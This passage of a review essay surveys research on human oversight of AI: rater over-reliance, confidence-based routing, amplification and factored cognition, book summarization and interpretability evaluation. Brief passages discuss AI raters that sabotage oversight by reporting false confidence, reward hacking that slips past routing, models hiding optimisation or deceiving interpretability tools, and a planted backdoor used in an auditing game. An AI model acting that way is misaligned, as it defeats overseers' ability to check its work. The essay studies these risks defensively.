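Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam results and found that people were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. People may talk longer about harder questions, so this does not show that conversation caused the mistakes. But Recchia and colleagues took the finding as a sign that participants might have succeeded with the simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

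A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. If a person either knows the answer or guesses among four options, she must know about 42.9% of the answers to score 57.2% unaided. Suppose she accepts the model's answer to every other question, and it is right on 57.2% of them, its score when asked directly. She would then score:

0.429 + (0.571 × 0.572) ≈ 0.756

This is 75.6%, almost exactly what participants scored with the model's help. The estimate is probably too high, because the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. On the story questions, the same strategy would give about 72%, while participants actually scored 76.8%. For those questions, they could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story. A person who accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know the answer herself needs no skill at detecting its mistakes, and this strategy helps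 her less as the model comes to know everything she does.

For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers (p = 0.007).

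Each person therefore had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people eventually answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Only 40 people, about one in five of the 192, overcame the model's mistake through their questioning, either by catching it contradicting itself or by working out the answer from questioning it in different ways.

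In a second experiment, people did online research to check longer answers from GPT-4. Some also received research guidance from the same model, but the guidance gave no overall advantage. Afterwards, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues connect these results to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A rater who expects a model to be right may interpret the evidence as supporting its answer.

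A rater may reject a flawed answer for a bad reason, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that she found the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors for research on flawed reasoning and scalable oversight. Researchers can use annotations like these to compare the flaw a rater or critic reports with the actual one.

### When people accept wrong help

Over-reliance means accepting a model's help when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the model. Their ratings would then add nothing to the model's own.

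Researchers can measure over-reliance on AI help by planting errors in it. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos on ten dimensions, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. By comparing the two rounds, the researchers could see whether the experts moved towards the planted errors. The first round also provided a standard that the AI had not influenced.

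*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of showing people an AI fact-checker's work. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts or versions of its output, and a tenth had no help. The main comparison covered 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident.

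People who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences it judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did significantly worse than people without help on the sentences it got wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

People who saw only the search results and quotations avoided this trade-off. Their accuracy was 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. The second figure was slightly, but not significantly, above the 61.5% of unaided people. This was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Even this evidence is fairly weak because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would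 be about 19%.

The benefit also disappeared as raters gained practice. By a later round, unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output, including the fact-checker's confidence, reduced accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Assistance that helps new raters may therefore make experienced ones less accurate. In a separate test, offering raters a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

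### Showing both sides

If one persuasive explanation causes over-reliance, developers could show people a case for each answer. Recchia and colleagues did this for half their participants before the conversation with the model. These people moved less towards the model's original answer, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but they did not improve significantly more during the session. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329.

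Jain and colleagues showed one group two versions of the fact-checker's output that argued for opposite verdicts. This neither helped people when the fact-checker was right nor misled them when it was wrong. Participants may have ignored this help, since it was twice as long as any other kind. The fact-checker also had no training in arguing for both sides.

### Showing help only to people who are unsure

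A person could answer alone first and see the model's help only if she is unsure, so that the model doesn't influence judgements she can make herself. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to decide before seeing it. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants did something similar, asking the chatbot for facts and definitions before asking for its answer.

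Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave an initial answer before seeing the model's, but often deferred to the model anyway. Their confidence was also a poor guide to when they needed help. On questions where they thought they were doing better than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. A system that withheld help on those questions would have left many mistakes uncorrected.

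### Routing cases between people and models

Developers can also send each case to either a person or the model, depending on which is likely to judge it better. To do this, Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. If this was above 62%, they accepted that verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of several people.

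Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was 87.7% accurate and people's majority verdicts were 80.6% accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were 71.3% accurate and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest gave about 30 more correct answers than using the fact-checker, the better judge overall, on every sentence, and raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = 0.012).

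Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations. Some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain. In the later round, routing produced 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with it. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so accuracy may be slightly lower on new sentences.

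Routing by confidence works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It was a fairly good guide in this experiment, but the fact-checker still gave about 125 of its roughly 236 wrong verdicts with enough confidence to bypass people. In a training signal, such mistakes leave room for reward hacking that nobody would see. Jain and colleagues also warn that future AI raters might sabotage the process, and such a rater could report high confidence in a false verdict.

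Developers could guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts. At the error rate in this experiment, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 mistakes. Ordinary raters would probably miss some of them, so developers would need people as reliable as the trained fact-checkers who produced the answer key.

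## Breaking questions into subquestions

In iterated amplification, a person helps produce the answer by deciding which easier questions to ask and how to use the replies, whereas a rater assisted by a critic judges an answer that somebody else produced. Researchers have mostly tested separately whether a model can learn from decompositions and whether people can write useful ones.

### The amplification loop

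Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model in training X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion, which X answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer to the original question, and software stores the whole exchange.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the stored exchanges to predict what H would write at each point.
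3. H′ takes H's place and works through many more questions with X. Software stores each question with its final answer.
4. X learns to give those final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

A stored exchange with k subquestions has the form (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). The human data are the subquestions Q₁ to Qₖ and the final answer A. The original question Q comes from a collection that the developers chose, and X gives the answers A₁ to Aₖ.

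H′ saves H's time. It only has to learn how to ask subquestions and combine replies, so it should need far fewer examples than a model that has to learn the whole task. But H can't write all the examples at the start. X begins by answering at random, so in the early exchanges H gets useless replies and can answer only the easy questions, unaided. Once X has learned those easy answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns too. An H′ trained only on early exchanges would have no examples of H using a good reply, so developers have to collect new exchanges and update H′ throughout training.

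### A worked example

One task that Christiano and colleagues used involves a permutation, a rearrangement of a set of items. For example, each of 64 numbered boxes might contain a slip with the number of the box to visit next, with every number on exactly one slip. The task is then to find which box someone who starts at box 5 will reach after 64 steps.

Taking 64 steps is the same as taking 32 steps twice. Suppose that box 5 leads to box 17 after 32 steps, and box 17 leads to box 40 after another 32. H writes three things:

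- the subquestion "Where does box 5 lead after 32 steps?";
- the subquestion "Where does box 17 lead after 32 steps?", once X has answered the first one;
- the final answer, "Box 40", which repeats X's second reply.

H doesn't need to know anything else about the boxes. The same method splits a 32-step question into two 16-step questions, then into questions of 8, 4 and 2 steps. After six halvings, only single steps remain, and H can look these up. An odd number leaves one step over, so H splits seven steps into three, three more, and then one. The questions in the experiment went up to 63 steps.

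Following every branch to the bottom would take 64 look-ups, as many as walking from box to box. Amplification saves work because X retains what it has learned. Once X can answer 32-step questions directly, H or H′ needs to break a 64-step question down by only one level to produce a training example. X learns from the answers and never has to imitate H's steps, so it may end up using a completely different method.

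Mistakes at one level can also cause mistakes at the next. If X is right about 99% of 32-step questions and its errors are independent, it will answer two such questions correctly about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues observed that X working with H′ was slightly less accurate at each level than X alone was at the level below.

They tested five tasks and counted the calls to H over the whole of training:

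| Task | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where does this item end up after a given number of steps? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable, which depends on others? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching this pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this item's group? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links separate these two points in a network? | 24,000 |

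A comparison model, trained on correct answers in the ordinary way, needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification needed at least several hundred times fewer contributions from the expert. It reached similar accuracy with modestly more training steps and used about twice as much computation per question.

However, H was a short hand-written program that split every question in the same way and made no mistakes, so it was much easier to imitate than a person. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and thought that H′ might have to be a high-quality language model. Developers would also have to choose training questions that cover whatever H might ask, or X would never learn to answer the subquestions. This is easy when every subquestion is about the same boxes, but much harder when H can ask anything.

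They sketch a realistic case in which H compares two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask which design would be more useful, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to others, such as what comparable projects cost and how this one differs from them. With the answers, H has to decide how much construction disruption is acceptable for a faster service. No fact settles that, and X is supposed to learn H's values from many such decisions.

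### Solving problems in small pieces

Factored cognition means dividing thinking into many small tasks that people can do without knowing the larger purpose. Ought, a research organisation, spent about two years testing whether people can work this way. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question, but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, who each get 15 minutes too. If every copy can do the same, which questions could the group answer? Ought wanted records of people doing such small tasks because it knew of no other concrete way to turn deliberation into training data.

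In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they tried to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person saw one small part of the problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including discussion, and the groups solved only a few of the questions. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours.

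The rules caused some of the difficulty. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Participants also needed to agree on conventions, such as whether to hand back time they couldn't use, but had not settled on any by the end. To save time, the organisers planned to let people with the full background answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. Ought was confident that a practised group with more time could reliably answer SAT questions, but suspected that these questions did not test the hardest part of the problem.

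A parallel experiment, Relay, used a sequence of people instead of a tree of subquestions. Each person worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, solving four. The failures to solve the rest are weak evidence about decomposition, because the average puzzle received only about 70 minutes of work and some participants could not have solved such a puzzle alone even with unlimited time. They do show that mistakes can persist across handovers, as on one puzzle where a faulty line of code remained through a chain of 41 contributions because nobody had enough time to find it. The most useful contributors spent part of their ten minutes preparing for the next person by restating the problem more simply, writing tests or listing next steps.

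### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019, Ought turned from producing answers to checking them. One expert gave an honest answer about a text and another gave a wrong one. A judge who could not read the text had to choose between them, and could ask the experts further questions. Another judge then chose between their replies to each question, and so on until a judge could decide without asking anything. *What we do and why* (2019) says that Ought had not shown that this works reliably. It also reports that good strategies did not emerge on their own, which matters for anyone who hopes to collect decompositions from untrained people.

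The most detailed results come from a simpler experiment by Ought (2020), *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, with subclaims supported by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations to rebut it. The judge in an ordinary debate usually reads everything, but each judge here saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true, given the evidence for that step.

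The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The researchers also tested two simpler versions, in which judges saw the claim alone or the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Claims classified correctly |
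|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

The 100% in the top row is based on only two claims. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and the evidence helped them. But splitting the argument into subclaims helped little more, and Ought says the results don't establish a difference between the bottom two rows. Judges who decided whether the subclaims supported the main claim also had up to 200 more characters to read than those in the middle row, which might have given the longer arguments an advantage.

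These figures are the best the researchers could find after seeing the data. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that the outcome depended on how the researchers combined their estimates. In the bottom row, one judge's estimate of 23% or less for any step was roughly enough to reject the claim. When a step instead needed a median estimate above 75%, overall accuracy fell to 55%. The people who wrote the claims worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the experiment, and chose claims that suited short arguments.

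Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under one setting. In eight cases, the judges had failed to notice that some part of the claim had no evidence. One expert argued that a film was about high-school activists, quoting the review's references to "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer was actually mocking immature people in their twenties. Other details in the review made this clear, such as one of them having graduated from college, but the second expert could not fit these details into a 200-character rebuttal.

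Twelve true claims failed under the same setting. Mistakes by the experts contributed to eight of these failures. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small argument. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film feel experimental without using the word, and no short quotation conveys the effect of the whole passage.

The organisation finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool that initially helped people make forecasts.

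### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a model on human work at several levels of a task. A program cut each book into about 200 short sections, and the model, a version of GPT-3, summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, the model summarised each group, and the process repeated until there was one summary of the whole book. The model's input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book for context.

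People either wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two that the model had written. They never decided how to split a book, so in terms of the amplification loop, they supplied final answers but no subquestions. Wu and colleagues could simplify the method this way because every part of the task is itself summarization, so the same instructions and model work at every level.

Dividing the books into smaller tasks saved a lot of time. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. The project collected around 100,000 summaries and comparisons. In the same time, labellers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books. At the lowest level, writing a summary took about six and a half minutes, including reading, while a comparison took about two. After the first 10,000 or so human-written summaries,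 comparisons also improved the model more per hour of work.

To test the models, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-review site Goodreads. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Its average rating was still well below that of the human summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

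More human data from the higher levels did not help. Models trained only on the opening of each book (its first 10 to 13 sections and the summary that combines them) did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. The final model trained at every level was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they were given were less coherent. People's judgements may therefore become less reliable at higher levels, where the model's earlier mistakes have built up.

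The instructions made these mistakes hard to catch. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it was based on, which above the lowest level was a set of earlier summaries. If the model had misread chapter 3, a later summary that repeated the error would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues thought that letting labellers consult the book might have helped, but the models could not take in enough text for this, and it would have made the labellers' work harder.

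### Whether important questions can be split

Ought's judges and OpenAI's model both went wrong when the meaning of one part depended on another. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model had only a short passage without that context and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues regard this as a problem with decomposition as well as with their model, because decomposition assumes that people or models can do the parts separately. In a mystery novel, a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 30. Resentment may build up through dozens of remarks, each too small to appear in the summary of its chapter.

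Part of the reply is that the program always gave the same instruction, to summarise, whereas a person could ask for something more specific. After reading how the mystery ends, she could ask what chapter 2 says about the gardener. If she suspected that a marriage was failing, she could ask about every conversation between the couple. H could do this in amplification, because each subquestion can depend on earlier answers. Wu and colleagues also suggest that a learned method of splitting the task might solve some of their problems, though not necessarily all. But someone would still have to suspect that the marriage was failing before asking about it, and would have no reason to if no summary mentioned the marriage.

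Christiano and colleagues set a low standard for success, and a decomposition doesn't have to be efficient to meet it. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X can learn from the result, and the next round starts from a better model. The copies can work one after another, so a task that is hard to do in parallel is not a problem. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though careers and rivalries get in the way, and the copies have neither. The trained model doesn't keep the decomposition, so it may learn to consider a problem as a whole even though the answers it learned from were produced by splitting the problem into parts.

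The slow progress of the SAT groups is weak evidence against amplification, because amplification compares one copy of a model with a person who coordinates several copies, and the 2018 experiments had neither. The time that groups lost also matters less, since a model would answer most of the subquestions. But the argument for amplification requires an improvement in every round, not just the early ones. If people get worse answers by splitting up a type of question than one model gets by considering it whole, training on the split answers would make the model worse at that type of question.

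The comparison with organisations also has a weakness, because colleagues usually know what their project is for and share years of background, while participants in factored cognition are deliberately given neither. An engineer who knows that she is designing a hospital can notice that a corridor is too narrow for a bed, but she can't if she sees only a question about the cheapest legal width for a corridor. H could include the purpose in the subquestion and add more background whenever it seemed useful. However, each addition makes the task larger, and the tasks are easy to check and learn from because they are small.

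Hubinger considers a version of amplification in which the model simply imitates the person's assisted answers. With unlimited training, the model would answer like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Such a system could compete with other kinds of advanced AI if people can always break a task they cannot do into easier ones, but not if some important tasks depend on flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce. He adds that only the trained people who supply the data need to be able to break tasks down this way. That ability therefore depends partly on recruitment and practice, and Ought's participants had little time to practise.

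None of these experiments settles the dispute. They used short texts, puzzles and novels, so success on any of them would not have shown that people can decompose a question about economic policy. A failure can always be due to inexperience, poor software or a tree that was too small. The results are most useful as a guide to which questions are likely to be hard to decompose. These are questions whose evidence is spread thinly over a lot of material, and questions where the meaning of one part depends on the rest.

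### Who writes the subquestions now

Since 2021, people have done less of the work of splitting questions themselves. In 2022, Ought released a programming library and a tutorial for combining many calls to a language model. With such tools, a person writes the decomposition once, as a program, and models apply it to any number of questions. This takes far less human work than writing subquestions for every case. But unless the program lets the model choose some of the steps, the procedure is again fixed, which caused problems with the novels.

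In recent proposals, models choose how to break up a question. In both the prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) and the protocol from Li et al. (2026), an AI debater breaks its claim into subclaims, and people are needed only for the judgements at the end. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested also did its own searching and reasoning before any person saw the result. None of this work involved developers training a commercial model on decompositions written by people.

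Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so they also no longer need decomposition to fit a book into their input. The version of GPT-3 in the book project could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Decomposition is still necessary for a person who has ten minutes to check a model's summary of a book. A tree of summaries lets her trace a surprising sentence back to the passage it came from, which Wu and colleagues listed among the advantages of their method.

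Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable X would eventually suggest subquestions itself, but they also relied on the person's choice of subquestions to convey what a good answer is. If a model compares the two transport designs without asking how either would serve disabled passengers, it may make a recommendation the person would reject, even if every reply she sees is accurate. She then has to notice the missing question, and Ought's judges overlooked this kind of gap in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

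## Reading the output of interpretability tools

In microscope AI, people learn from the activity inside a model, whereas debate judges, raters and people who split questions work with what a model writes. Microscope AI works only if interpretability tools reveal something true about the model and people understand what the tools show.

### The microscope AI procedure

Hubinger's procedure breaks down into four steps, and people do the work in the last three:

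1. Developers train a model to predict a body of data that they want to understand.
2. People use interpretability tools to check that the model only predicts and has not begun to optimise, which means searching for actions that achieve some goal. If it has, they stop.
3. People use the tools to work out what the model has learned about the data.
4. People use that knowledge to make decisions.

Suppose researchers train a model to predict which patients will develop a disease. A doctor could use the model to get a prediction for each patient. A researcher using the model as a microscope would look for the patterns behind the predictions, and might find that the model combines two blood measurements nobody had thought to compare. The researcher could then test that combination in a clinical trial.

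The plan fails if nobody can separate prediction from optimisation. A model that can predict the best action for a company probably has to do something like search for that action, so a pure predictor might have to exclude such questions. The tools must also detect optimisation before the model can hide it, and the knowledge must be worth the effort of extracting it. Hubinger thinks it could be worth it for a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive. It would not help with controlling a robot's hands, or with decisions so minor and numerous that employing a person to make them would cost too much.

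Olah was unusual in believing that people could understand a whole network. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable code, which might be as long as the Linux kernel. He expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models improved, up to about human level, and then alien to people. Hubinger suggests that people might still be able to understand models beyond that point with help from AI.

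### Three questions about a feature

A feature is a pattern in a network's activity that represents something, such as stripes in a picture or a mention of watermelon in a text. Researchers have often studied the single units of image models, the network's basic components, as possible features. For language models, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's activity into a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once.

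People can do three tasks with a feature:

- explain it, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and saying what they have in common;
- predict which new inputs will activate it;
- rate an explanation that another person or a model has written.

Predictions are the easiest to score because researchers can run the model on the new input and see whether the feature responds, without needing an expert to tell them the right answer.

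For example, a participant might see nine pictures that strongly activate a unit, of zebras, striped shirts and awnings, and nine that barely activate it. She then sees a tiger and a lion, and picks the tiger. Over 40 trials, each about a different unit, someone who guesses will get 20 right on average, and 26 or more about 4% of the time. Guessing would produce a score of 32 (80%) or more about once in 11,000 attempts.

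If she recognises the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, her expected score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 2. A score of 80% therefore corresponds to recognising the answer in 60% of the trials, and does not mean that she understood 80% of the units.

### How well people predict a feature's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) used this task to test feature visualisation, in which a program generates artificial images that strongly activate part of a network. In an experiment with ten people, participants chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing artificial images and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs, which were meant as a simple baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. Without any example images, they did little better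 than chance.

In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about such networks did not do significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.44). So an organisation might not need specialists for this task, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest advantage. People were more accurate when they saw more example images. With only one, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for artificial images.

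Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the task to more than 1,900 online workers, using 767 units from nine image models. They discarded over 40% of the responses, mostly from workers who failed attention checks. When the examples were photographs, the remaining workers scored about 80% across the models. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

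GoogLeNet is another name for Inception V1, which Olah had found easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no sign that the improvement he described had continued in later image models. Their experiment tested single units, so it could not show whether features spread across many units had become clearer.

The score of 80% also depended on using the pictures that activated each unit most and least. For two of the models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing pictures from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were artificial images. A person who recognises what activates a unit most may therefore still be unable to predict its response to more ordinary pictures, and those responses matter for understanding what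 the model usually does.

Olah thought that people could understand a network if they were willing to inspect every neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running their test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. GoogLeNet has only 6.8 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The test would also measure how well people understand each unit separately, not how well they understand the way units work together.

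### Rating an explanation

Raters who see only the images that activate a unit most strongly may approve an explanation that is too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs, the explanation "animals" fits all of these images, and the raters never learn that cats and horses don't activate it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how well an explanation matches a unit's activity across a collection of images. Raters mark whether each image contains the proposed concept, and the researchers calculate the correlation between these marks and the unit's activity. "Animals" would score badly because many of the marked images would not activate the unit.

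Testing one explanation with three raters per image would cost about $600. Raters also make mistakes, and in a trial with clear concepts such as lizards, about 13% of ratings were wrong. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others, so only about 6% of the images she marks will contain a lizard.

A majority vote does not solve this problem. Suppose that 1% of images contain a lizard, that raters err independently, and that two out of three mark a particular image. The probability that it contains a lizard is:

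(0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13) ÷ (0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.13² × 0.87) ≈ 0.06

If two of the three raters mark the image as showing a lizard, a majority vote would record a lizard, although the probability that the image shows one is only 6%. If all three mark it, the probability rises to 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of calculation instead of voting and needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

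They saved more by choosing which images to show raters. A random sample may contain no lizards, so they used a cheap image model to find images that probably contained the concept and activated the unit. They showed raters more of those images and corrected for the uneven sampling afterwards, which reduced the cost about thirtyfold. Together, the two methods lowered the cost of their main study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

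That study compared methods of generating explanations automatically. The best method overall described a unit as a weighted combination of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It did better than recent methods that use large language models, so an explanation in fluent prose is not necessarily more accurate.

### When models write and score the explanations

Researchers have automated most of this work for language models. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard method. Researchers collect texts that activate a feature, and a language model writes an explanation of what the texts have in common. Another model uses the explanation to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the researchers compare its predictions with the feature's actual activity.

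Using a language model to explain features and score the explanations is very cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 did both for 540 features for about $50, or 9 cents each. Scoring accounted for $45 of that. Human testing of GoogLeNet comes to about $3.60 per unit, based on Zimmermann and colleagues' costing, although the task is different.

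These scores are checked against the feature's real activity, so they don't rest only on the scoring model's opinion. But a feature can score well even if it responds to only some of the texts that fit its explanation. For example, a feature that seems to stand for harmful requests might miss half of them, and anyone using it to study how the model handles such requests would learn only about the half it responds to.

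Tian and colleagues tested for this by giving a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asking it to write ten similar ones, and measuring how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose explanations had scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 responded to half the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. These figures exclude the nearly 80% of an initial sample of 10,000 features that the researchers had filtered out, mostly because the features were rare or failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

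The low scores could have been the fault of the model that wrote the texts, so the researchers asked people. Annotators compared 102 texts with examples that activated a feature, without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Text written for the feature that failed to activate it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
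| Text written for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The annotators' ratings suggest that most failures came from the features rather than the generated texts. With so few texts, there could still be a real difference of several percentage points between the top two rows. Even so, about a hundred human judgements were enough to check an automatic method that researchers can apply to thousands of features.

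The automatic scores can also be too low. Tian and colleagues looked at features that responded reliably but had poorly rated explanations. Most seemed easy to interpret, and they attributed the low ratings to noise in the scoring. In early tests, they had found that including automatic explanations in the instructions for generating texts made those texts less likely to activate the feature. Some of the explanations seemed too general, as "animals" would be for a unit that responds only to dogs.

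Researchers can instruct a model judge to watch for this fault. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a prompt for rating, from 1 to 5, how consistently a feature's strongest responses share one clear property. The judge's instructions are to be cautious about vague explanations such as "important words" and not to reward explanations that describe only the topic of a sentence. People could rate a sample of features using the same instructions to check how often the model judge applies them correctly.

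Microscope AI gives another reason to keep testing people. A long list of statistical regularities might let one model predict another's activity very accurately, and so score well as an explanation, but mean nothing to the person who has to make a decision. Testing whether people can predict a feature's response after reading its explanation would reveal this problem.

### Searching for a planted flaw

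Inspecting a model for dangerous behaviour is a less defined task than explaining a feature, because nobody tells the inspectors where to look. In 2019, Olah's team at OpenAI was measuring progress on this with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the altered network and has to identify the change with interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong.

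The game has a known answer, so researchers can measure how often auditors find it. But an auditor who knows there is a flaw will keep looking until she finds one, whereas in a real inspection she has to decide when to stop. Including some unaltered networks would show how often auditors report a flaw that isn't there. To measure how much the interpretability tools help, researchers would also need a comparison group with the same time to test the network in other ways.

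The altered network in the auditing game does nothing to conceal the change. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* predicts that this sort of inspection will be useful as long as the model is not trying to deceive the tools. Hubinger thinks it could be very hard to build tools that work on a deceptive model. Success in the game would therefore be better evidence that the tools can find accidental faults than that they can detect deliberate deception.

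### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the last two steps of microscope AI, in which people learn something from a model and use it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had found many human chess concepts in its network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

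They searched for the concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. They compared the network's activity during the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with its activity during worse sequences. For each concept, they looked for a set of weights, mostly zero, that gave the preferred sequence a higher score at every move. These weights represent the concept.
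3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in new positions.
4. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive.

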